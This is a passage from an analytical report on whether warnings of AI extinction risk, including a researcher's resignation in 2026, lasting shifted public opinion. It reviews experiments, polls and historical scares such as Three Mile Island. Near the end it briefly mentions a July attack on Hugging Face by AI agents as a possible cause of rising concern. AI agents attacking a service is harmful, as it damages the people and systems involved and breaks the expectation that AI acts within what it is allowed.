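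Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. The result most favourable to the distraction theory came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. In June, with more participants, those who had read about extinction rated it 0.11 points higher. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Google searches in 2023 also showed no drop in interest in AI's present harms.

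The experiments used random assignment, so the headlines must have caused any real difference between the groups. But the participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and answered after reading five headlines on one theme, without seeing any counterarguments. In two of the experiments, the researchers also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they discuss only beliefs in the main article.

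Trippenbach and colleagues, whose search data the previous section described, came closer to measuring action. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans from online panels about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. Everyone answered 15 questions and saw a typical message three or four times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as very important.

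Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Because respondents choose between messages, the method measures how persuasive each message is relative to the others, not in absolute terms. One theme would come last whether all six were highly persuasive or none were. Each theme has only three messages, so one bad sentence can lower its score a lot. A line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality did this to the mental health theme. Respondents were also predicting what would move them, which people are not always good at. In focus groups, participants cared deeply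 about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer, and they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. The top-scoring theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

The researchers have a professional interest in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They worry about extinction themselves, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme come last. But a Seismic report earlier that year had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, and the new results supported it.

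A third study measured the effect of a much longer message. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University. He then had a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and afterwards the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers of 89 people before and after the event. Respondents said how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if its developers went largely unimpeded.

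The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, but most respondents didn't change their answer. They chose between seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The rise was largest among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, averaging 12 points, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but the group is too small to show a trend.

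This audience was far from typical, since its members had chosen to attend an evening talk about human extinction and 93 per cent of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. When AI researchers were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey, without the clause about unimpeded companies, their average answer was 16.2 per cent. The study of the audience had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, as Kestin and Soares disclose.

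The study is some evidence against the idea that a stark extinction message automatically produces denial, since only six people lowered their estimates after an hour of it. But the people most inclined to deny the danger probably didn't attend, and some of the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have left early.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings have not mobilised the public: people avoid thoughts of death, have poor intuition for exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI, but the older research allows a partial check.

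According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. One version predicts that a message mentioning death will work badly at first, while people are pushing the thought away, and better after a delay. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this with the 89 samples in which the message used the word "death", and concluded that the data did not support it. Their figures are slightly more favorable to the theory than that. On the day of the message, the average effect was 0.16 when it mentioned death and 0.34 when it did not. They treated the two as equal because the confidence intervals overlap, but requiring no overlap is stricter than the usual test for a difference. Adding the variances gives the difference of 0.18 a standard error of about 0.08, which would normally make it significant. This is only weak evidence,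 because it is one comparison among many and the experiments were on different subjects.

Even if the hint is right, mentioning death made the messages less effective but did not make them backfire. Their effect more than two weeks later was 0.35, so the theory gives little reason to expect extinction warnings to fail in the long run. The message test also fits the theory poorly. Messages about children did very well, although the subject kept reminding focus group participants of teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. If people avoid only the thought of their own death, weapons of mass destruction should have done as badly as AI as a topic.

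People tend to underestimate exponential growth. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every month, it reaches 2 after a month and 4,096 after a year, but someone who expects it to keep rising by 1 a month will guess 13. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments in which even highly educated people made this kind of mistake. This bias could well explain why many people think powerful AI is further off than its developers do. It doesn't explain the ranking of the messages, because the warning that AI will take most jobs came first and also depends on rapid progress. And nobody needs to understand exponential growth to follow Hinton's example of a machine that removes people to reduce carbon dioxide.

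There is better evidence for the lack of personal reference, though it is indirect. The original research found that people remember information better if they have related it to themselves, but they may remember a warning without acting on it. In the meta-analysis, though, fear appeals did change behaviour when they stressed personal risk as well as severity, but not when they stressed severity alone. In one experiment it includes, by Powell in 1965, a threat to the listener's family had an effect of 0.84 on attitudes, a threat to the nation 0.01 and a threat to the listener −0.52. The experiment had only 80 men, so those numbers could easily be flukes, but they match the success of messages about children, which even people without children ranked second.

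A simpler explanation is that many people find extinction unlikely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated it as less likely than immediate harms, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which the public and experts call catastrophe improbable. In Witte's terms, these listeners stop at the first judgement, before they feel fear or avoid the message. Disbelief and avoidance can look the same in a message test, but the difference matters because a disaster caused by an AI system would give disbelievers the evidence they need, while avoiders would still need a remedy. A future experiment could distinguish the two by asking people how likely they think extinction is before showing them the messages, and by giving half of them something definite to do.

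### How long persuasion lasts

The three AI studies above each surveyed people in a single sitting, with no follow-up, so they can't show whether the change in belief lasted even a week.

The best-known evidence on how persuasion fades comes from politics. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised about $2 million of television and radio advertising at the start of Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign, with the campaign's agreement. They randomly varied when the television ads began in each media market and how many ran, and tracked opinion with a daily telephone poll. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the ads ran. Their effect on the following week was −0.17 points, which is close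 to zero.

The effects of other messages last longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion articles. Readers' views moved about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change persisted for at least a month. This may be because readers can later repeat an article's argument to themselves, whereas an advertisement for a governor everybody already knows may add only a passing good impression. That explanation is a guess, because the two studies also differed in their subjects and methods. If it is right, the effect of a viral post that merely frightens people should fade like an advertisement's, faster than the effect of a long interview that explains the reasons.

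The effects of fear appeals do not seem to vanish within days. In the meta-analysis, 27 samples measured the outcome more than two weeks after the message, and their average effects were no smaller than those measured on the first day. But researchers who plan a late follow-up may also use stronger messages, which could explain this result, and an effect that lasts two weeks may not last a year.

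The half-life formula used earlier for attention can also be applied to a message's effect. If the effect halves every month, about one part in 4,000 is left after a year. If it halves every six months, a quarter is left. A single message can therefore pass a one-year test only if its effect fades extremely slowly or it leaves behind something permanent, such as a new habit of noticing stories about AI. Repeated messages could also sustain the effect for a year, even if no single message's effect lasted that long.

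A small remaining effect is also hard to detect. An experiment needs roughly 15.7/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual level of significance. For the average fear appeal, with d = 0.29, that is about 190 people per group. If only a quarter of the effect survives a year later, researchers need to survey about 3,000 people per group again at that point. The largest of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had about 1,200 per group. A delayed survey of ordinary size that found no effect would therefore not prove that the effect had gone.

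### The Day After

Campaigners who believe fear works often cite *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. More than 80 million Americans watched it. Trippenbach and colleagues say it changed both public opinion and policy, which is awkward for their argument because nuclear war is also an existential threat. They reply that nuclear war was not an abstract threat, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

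*The Day After* may have changed its audience's attitudes less than its reputation suggests. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports random telephone surveys across the country on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Many people had expected the film to shift attitudes to the arms race significantly, but the paper's subtitle, *The unexpected results of a televised drama*, suggests that it did not. The surveys may have missed part of the effect, because weeks of publicity could already have influenced the people interviewed before the film.

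Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned the same people two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. They asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help to prevent it, which are close to what this report calls salience and efficacy. Their results contradicted the impression left by reports of opinion polls, so the film may have had effects that the polls did not capture. But people chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more ready to change. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this study as evidence of the film's success, but it can't support a claim about lasting opinion or about policy.

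The longer trend, though, suggests that the film was more a product of the scare than its cause. Another Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, found that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared. Despite the film's enormous publicity, the public saw nuclear war as no more imminent afterwards.

The claim about policy rests largely on one viewer, President Ronald Reagan. Mental Floss recounts that he saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Deterrence was already his policy, though opponents of nuclear weapons could welcome the aim of preventing nuclear war.

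## Opinion polls before and after the warnings of 2023 and 2026

An experiment shows how a warning affects people who have just read it, but measuring its effect on a whole country requires polls that asked the same question before and after the warning. Few pollsters did this. Our World in Data, a research site linked to Oxford University, notes that long-run comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys capture a single moment. The few repeated questions suggest that general worry about AI and fear of extinction have changed differently over time.

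### General concern rose in 2023 and stayed up

The best long series comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew recruits its panel of respondents by drawing home addresses at random. Pew Research Center (2026) lists all six waves with their dates, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks them down by age. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

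| Interviews | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Among adults as a whole, practically all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. Those two waves used identical wording, and the longer introduction appeared only in 2021. The rise was 14 points. The August wave had 11,201 respondents, and even if the December wave had had only 1,000, the margin of error for the change would have been about three points. Most of the rise was matched by a fall in the share who felt equally concerned and excited, from 46 to 36 per cent. The share who were mainly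 excited fell from 15 to 10 per cent.

Concern then stayed almost level. The two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is within the margin of error and could easily be chance. The margin was 1.6 points in 2025, according to Mahoning Matters, and 1.8 in 2026, which gives √(1.6² + 1.8²) = 2.4 points for the difference. In August 2024, a year after the jump, concern was still 13 points above its December 2022 level, so the change counts as lasting. In June 2026, more than two months before Coxon resigned, it was 14 points above that level.

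Overall concern stayed level between 2023 and 2026 because two large changes cancelled out. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park emphasise the young and write, correctly, that concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years. But among 50-to-64-year-olds, two-thirds of that rise has since disappeared, leaving concern four points above its level of December 2022. If each wave had about 900 people of that age, the margin of error for the change would be 4.6 points, so the 2023 jump in this group passed the test after one year but no longer clearly passes it after three. The figures don't explain why. Younger adults were the least worried group in 2023 and have become more worried since, which is hard to attribute to warnings issued three years earlier.

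Yearly polls also miss any change that reverses before the next wave. For example, concern might have reached 60 per cent in June 2023, just after the extinction statement, and fallen back to 52 by August, and the table would not show it.

### ChatGPT and Hinton in the same eight months

Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld that a 14-point movement in eight months was "a notable shift in public opinion", but one reading before and one after cannot show how much of it was due to Hinton, who left Google halfway through the interval. The spread of chatbots may also have raised concern. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December interviews, when concern was still about where it had been in 2021, so the release did not alarm the country at once. Between then and August, tens of millions of people tried it, OpenAI released GPT-4, and teachers and employers began to worry about what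 the technology could do.

Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points between the two waves, to 33 per cent. In December, 31 per cent of that group were mainly concerned, against 39 per cent of people who had heard only a little. If the newly informed had adopted the views of the group they joined, overall concern would have fallen by about half a point (0.07 × 8). Instead, concern rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little. Greater awareness alone therefore does not explain the rise. People were reacting to something about what they heard or saw, which could have been an extinction warning or a pupil's machine-written essay.

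The wording of Pew's question also makes a rise in its figure poor evidence that more people believed Hinton. The question asks about the use of AI in daily life, so someone who fears for their job or privacy can answer "concerned" without thinking of extinction. Age differences suggest that the two worries are distinct. In August 2023, people over 65 were the most concerned about AI in daily life and people under 30 the least. Four months earlier, when the polling company YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, the order was reversed, with 60 per cent of adults under 30 at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30 per cent of those over 65.

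### Fear of extinction fell, then came back

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might cause "the end of the human race". This is much closer to what Hinton and Coxon warned about. But YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the usual formula for sampling error is only a rough guide. The table combines those who were very concerned and somewhat concerned.

| Interviews | Respondents | Concerned |
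|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The first reading, from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), came twelve days after the date of the pause letter and four weeks before Hinton left Google. When YouGov asked again in November, after his departure, the extinction statement and the summit at Bletchley Park, concern was three points lower. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.3 points for that change, so there may have been a small real fall. There was no large rise that lasted until the end of the year. If Hinton frightened many people in May, the effect had gone by November or something else had offset it.

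A year later, concern had fallen to 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs' report of YouGov's survey. The ten-point fall since April 2023 is too large to be sampling error, even if the margin of error is doubled. Concern was 37 per cent in March 2025, then rose to 43 per cent in June (YouGov, 2025) and was 45 per cent the following spring (YouGov, 2026), statistically the same as in April 2023. The share who were very concerned was 19 per cent in April 2023, 16 per cent in June 2025 and 18 per cent in 2026, while the share who were somewhat concerned was 27 per cent all three times.

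Some of this movement could come from differences between the surveys. The question was the last of three in April 2023, but in 2026 it was the thirtieth that YouGov published from a long questionnaire, and it followed a list of fifteen other harms. The polls of 3 April and November 2023 covered all adults, while those of June 2025 and spring 2026 covered only adult citizens. Critics of the first poll also said it had primed people, because the question before the one about concern quoted the pause letter on "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov responded within days by running a second poll. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then put the question about concern only to those who did not call this impossible, and left the pause question until the end. The share who were concerned was again 46 per cent. This single test makes a ten-point effect from question order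 less likely, though it does not prove that order never matters.

The more serious gap is that YouGov has no figure from before the pause letter, so nobody knows how many Americans feared extinction by AI in, say, 2021. If 25 per cent did, even the low of December 2024 was a lasting increase, but if 36 per cent did, the rise produced by the warnings and ChatGPT together faded completely.

In 2016 YouGov began asking Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share who picked robots or AI was 5 per cent that year and 7 per cent in February 2022. After the statement of May 2023 it was 17 per cent, and no other cause had gained (YouGov 2023). AI was still far behind nuclear war, which 55 per cent chose. The rise suggests that fear of AI was higher after the warnings than before ChatGPT, but the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed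 at around one in ten.

Support for action may also fade quickly, judging by the second April poll in America. On 3 April 2023, 69 per cent of those polled supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About a week later, YouGov put the same wording to a random third of its new sample, and 61 per cent supported it. The drop is larger than its margin of error of about five points. It may have occurred because the letter was more recent at the time of the first poll, or because different questions came before this one. The other two thirds saw either a neutral version or one that included critics' arguments, and support was 57 and 60 per cent respectively, so the wording mattered little.

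### Worry was rising again before Coxon

The recovery in YouGov's series began before Coxon and extended beyond fears of extinction. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and was 46 per cent in spring 2026. Polls from other organisations moved in the same direction.

Gallup (2026), which works with Bentley University to survey Americans about business, reports that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. In interviews in early May, nearly four in ten adults said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, according to Semafor. The Quinnipiac University Poll, which telephones random numbers, asks whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which it released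 in March, 55 per cent expected more harm, up from 44 per cent in April 2025.

In 2024, Gallup's and YouGov's respondents became less worried about AI, while Pew's stayed as worried as before. The different answer options may explain this. Someone whose worry eases a little but who has no enthusiasm for AI will still be "more concerned than excited", but might stop saying that AI does more harm than good. Whatever the reason, Pew's flat line doesn't prove that every kind of worry held steady after 2023.

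Worry about AI had been growing for more than a year by September 2026, so a poll that found more of it after Coxon's resignation than in 2025 would not show that he caused the increase. Measuring his effect requires a baseline poll from shortly before 8 September.

### September 2026

One poll has such a baseline. Reuters and the pollster Ipsos had been asking since March whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society. Over four days ending on 20 September, 39 per cent of 1,277 adults answered that it was negative, up from 36 per cent in August. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) presents this as a record. Suppose the August sample was the same size. The standard error of the difference is then

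√( (0.36 × 0.64)/1,277 + (0.39 × 0.61)/1,277 ) = 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. Dividing the three-point rise by the standard error gives z, the number of standard errors by which the two results differ:

z = 3 / 1.9 ≈ 1.6

The difference here is not significant at the usual level, because z is below 1.96. If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would still differ by three points or more about 12 per cent of the time.

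The answer depends somewhat on how many people Ipsos interviewed in August, because its samples vary. Another Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI had 4,531 respondents, according to da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. With that many in August, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points and z would rise to 1.95, almost exactly at the threshold for significance. The August poll would have needed about 4,800 respondents for the rise to be significant. Rounding adds further doubt, because a published rise from 36 to 39 per cent could be anything from two to four points. With equal samples, a four-point rise would be significant but a two-point rise would not.

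A record high is weaker evidence of a change in opinion than it seems. If a poll asks the same question seven times and opinion never changes, the last result will still be the highest one time in seven by chance. Reuters and Ipsos would have asked seven times if they repeated the question every month from March.

Coxon may still have had some effect. A pollster would need about 4,100 people in each wave to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 36 to 39 per cent. A poll of 1,277 can reliably detect a shift of six or seven points, but it will often miss one of three. The Reuters figures do make a jump on the scale of 2023 unlikely. Most Americans must also have come across the story, since 69 per cent said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

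Quinnipiac has an older baseline but uses a probability sample. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, repeated the March question about day-to-day life. The March interviews ended a week before publication. If the September schedule was similar, those interviews took place about two weeks after Coxon's thread. In September, 53 per cent expected more harm than good, two points fewer than in March, while the share who expected more good was unchanged at 34 per cent. March's margin of error was 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the change is 4.7 points, so the true change lies between a fall of about seven points and a rise of about three. This measure of worry did not grow noticeably over six months that included the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

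A question about day-to-day life might miss the fear that Coxon spread, because a person can be newly afraid that AI will one day kill everyone and still find it useful for drafting letters. YouGov's extinction question would be a better test. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were concerned in YouGov's 2026 poll, compared with 42 and 45 per cent in 2023. These results leave out moderates, so they don't give an overall figure. The article also appeared so soon after Coxon's thread that YouGov may well have finished the interviews before it. Even if it hadn't, the increase among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years.

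Some polling suggests that the warnings did raise concern. YouGov interviewed Americans for The Economist on 18–21 September, ten days after the thread, and published the results as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Britain it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after the same week of warnings. A sharp rise in several countries would be consistent with the warnings having an effect, but the same headlines could also result from a trend that was already upward. In America, pessimists already outnumbered optimists by 51 to 25 per cent in May (YouGov, 2026).

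### Polls that were asked only once

The most widely shared figures of September came from new questions. Politico's poll of more than 2,000 adults found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, a figure Common Dreams used in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

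These results show how worried people were in September, but not whether their worry had changed. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 said AI was likely to cause human extinction. That is far below Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, but the two questions differ too much for the figures to form a trend. The next table shows how widely the answers vary.

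| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov, February–March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| YouGov, March–April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

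Calling extinction likely means giving it a substantial chance, while people who are somewhat concerned that something "could potentially threaten" survival need only think the threat possible, and it may still be averted. Politico's "moderate risk" falls in between. The available answers also differ. YouGov let people choose "not sure", and 18 per cent did. Leaving them out raises the concerned share in spring 2026 from 45 to 55 per cent.

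"Concerned" is also ambiguous, since people may mean that an event is fairly probable or that it would be dreadful if it happened. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. More people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46 per cent) than about humanity ending in general (43 per cent). These figures are inconsistent as probabilities, because AI ending humanity is only one of the ways humanity could end. YouGov attributes the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the broader event that includes it. The same thing may have happened in 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" and got a slightly lower figure than it did for AI weeks later. Some people worry about a danger simply because a question names it, at least while they are answering.

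Quinnipiac's two surveys of 2026 are not evidence that concern about AI fell, because the figures come from different questions. In March, 80 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. The 73 per cent in September comes from a question about human survival. The March release contains no such question, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that in a one-off Politico poll only 26 per cent of respondents thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. That suspicion was common in replies to Hubinger but was a minority view among the public. The same poll found 17 per cent "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, although some of them may have chosen the end of the scale to express alarm rather than to estimate a probability. Even so, only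 6 per cent of Jain's voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

### What September 2027 can settle

If the same pollsters repeat these questions in September 2027, the results will show whether worry is higher than it was before Coxon resigned. A higher figure would meet the test for a lasting change, but it would not be enough to show that he caused it. Quinnipiac's measure rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, about a point a month, before he resigned. It then stopped rising. An analyst who extended the earlier trend would expect another large increase by late 2027, while one who extended the plateau would expect none, so they would reach different estimates of Coxon's effect. Monthly polling from before and after the event, like that of Reuters and Ipsos, would help more than two polls a year apart. A gradual trend could not easily explain a sudden rise in September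 2026 that lasted through the winter.

Pew's last two waves were in June, and another in June 2027 would come three months too early for the one-year test. Pew's baseline also predates the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, so a rise could be a response to the attack rather than to a researcher's warning.

A single poll after a year can also mislead. In December 2024, concern on YouGov's extinction question was ten points below its April 2023 level, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that the scare was over. By April 2026, concern had regained nearly all of those ten points.

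## Scares that led to lasting restrictions: nuclear power and genetically modified crops

The first big scare over AI is less than four years old, so we can't yet know its effects over decades. Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops are the standard examples of technologies that public fear held back for a generation. Restrictions on both outlasted the alarm, but fear played a smaller part than is usually assumed. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the Three Mile Island accident, which supposedly frightened the country. Europeans' dislike of GM food kept it out of the shops because supermarkets and a few governments acted on it. Both cases are famous because the opposition lasted, so we can use them to study how a scare leads to restrictions, but not to estimate how often that happens.

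### How a scare takes hold

Some dangers alarm people far more than their death tolls would suggest. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nerve gas, on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether the harm is delayed. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and factor analysis reduced most of them to two dimensions. The first is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and that endanger people other than those who benefit. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

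Slovic's 1987 review in the journal Science reported that people wanted the strictest regulation for the hazards they dreaded most. Nuclear power scored very high for both dread and unfamiliarity. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings closely followed annual deaths, ranked it twentieth. Genetic engineering scored near the top for unfamiliarity but only in the middle for dread.

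Slovic also co-wrote the best-known account of how the public comes to respond to an event. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) starts with an event, such as a leak, that produces information about a risk. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends pass on some of this information, drop some and add their own interpretations, which makes the risk appear larger or smaller. The risk tends to appear larger when there is a lot of information, when experts disagree, and when reports are dramatic or call up strong images. People then avoid a product, protest or demand new rules. These reactions have secondary effects, such as lost sales and higher insurance costs, which other people react to.

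A scare can hurt companies that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it.

The public response depends less on the number of victims than on what the event seems to foretell, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may change little because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident suggests that the technology is not under control and that worse will follow. One of their examples of a high-signal event, written 35 years before Hinton left Google, is the resignation of regulators or company officials for reasons of conscience, which leads people to conclude that managers are concealing the risks.

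Kasperson and colleagues present these ideas as a framework, not yet a theory, because they could not predict which risks would grow. Later research gives the framework some support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk grew in the retelling. A paper with almost the same title as the original, *Social amplification of risk*, compared 128 hazard events and found that amplification substantially shaped their social and economic impacts and varied systematically with the kind of risk.

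Lichtenberg explained the reach of Coxon's thread partly as an availability cascade. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) divide such a cascade into two processes that reinforce each other. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people profess the belief, or keep quiet about their doubts, to win approval. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, companies and officials who try to start a cascade by publicising vivid cases "availability entrepreneurs".

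An informational cascade can go wrong even if everyone behaves sensibly. Kuran and Sunstein cite an economic model by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch that shows why. Suppose that people in a town decide one after another whether a new food is safe. Each has a private hint that is right two times in three, and each can see earlier decisions but not the hints behind them. If the first two people agree, the third should copy them whatever her own hint, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same. If the first two disagree, their hints cancel out and the process starts again. The first two are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so the chance that the town settles on the wrong answer is

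(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

A belief shared by thousands of people may rest on two hints, so one convincing piece of public evidence can overturn it. Reputational pressure makes a belief harder to overturn, because doubters don't hear from one another. In either case, a law passed during the cascade can outlast the belief, because the law stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it.

Kuran and Sunstein want to insulate officials from this kind of popular pressure, though they accept that such campaigns can also draw useful attention to neglected problems. Their proposal relies on experts being able to tell a mistaken scare from a justified one. Kasperson and colleagues are warier of that assumption. They deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts, because fear and lost trust are among the harms an accident causes.

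### American opinion after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Opposition to American nuclear reactors began before any of them had a major accident. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* traces it to the 1960s, when environmentalists worried about power stations warming rivers. Nuclear weapons testing then raised questions about radioactive waste. Even so, 48 per cent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants in 1976 and 31 per cent were opposed, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

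On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody, but there were days of frightening news, including a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than 40 polls from the months that followed. The pollster Harris had been asking since 1975 whether people favoured building more nuclear plants, so its polls show how support fell after the accident and then recovered.

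| Harris poll | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Support recovered as the accident left the headlines, then fell again when a presidential commission published its report on the causes. By January 1980 supporters' lead was about half what it had been before the accident, and opposition had risen seven points. Only 15 to 20 per cent of Americans wanted to close every plant. Views on safety hardly changed, with 30 per cent calling nuclear plants "not so safe" in the week after the accident, two points more than in October 1978.

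Polls about local nuclear plants show a much larger shift, but most of it probably came before the accident at Three Mile Island. Gallup found that opposition to a plant in the respondent's area rose 15 points, from 45 per cent of Americans in June 1976 to 60 per cent in April 1979, days after the accident. But Harris had already found 56 per cent against a local plant in October 1978, and CBS News and the New York Times got practically the same answers when they repeated Harris's question after the accident. Pew's 14-point rise in concern about AI is similarly hard to attribute to one event.

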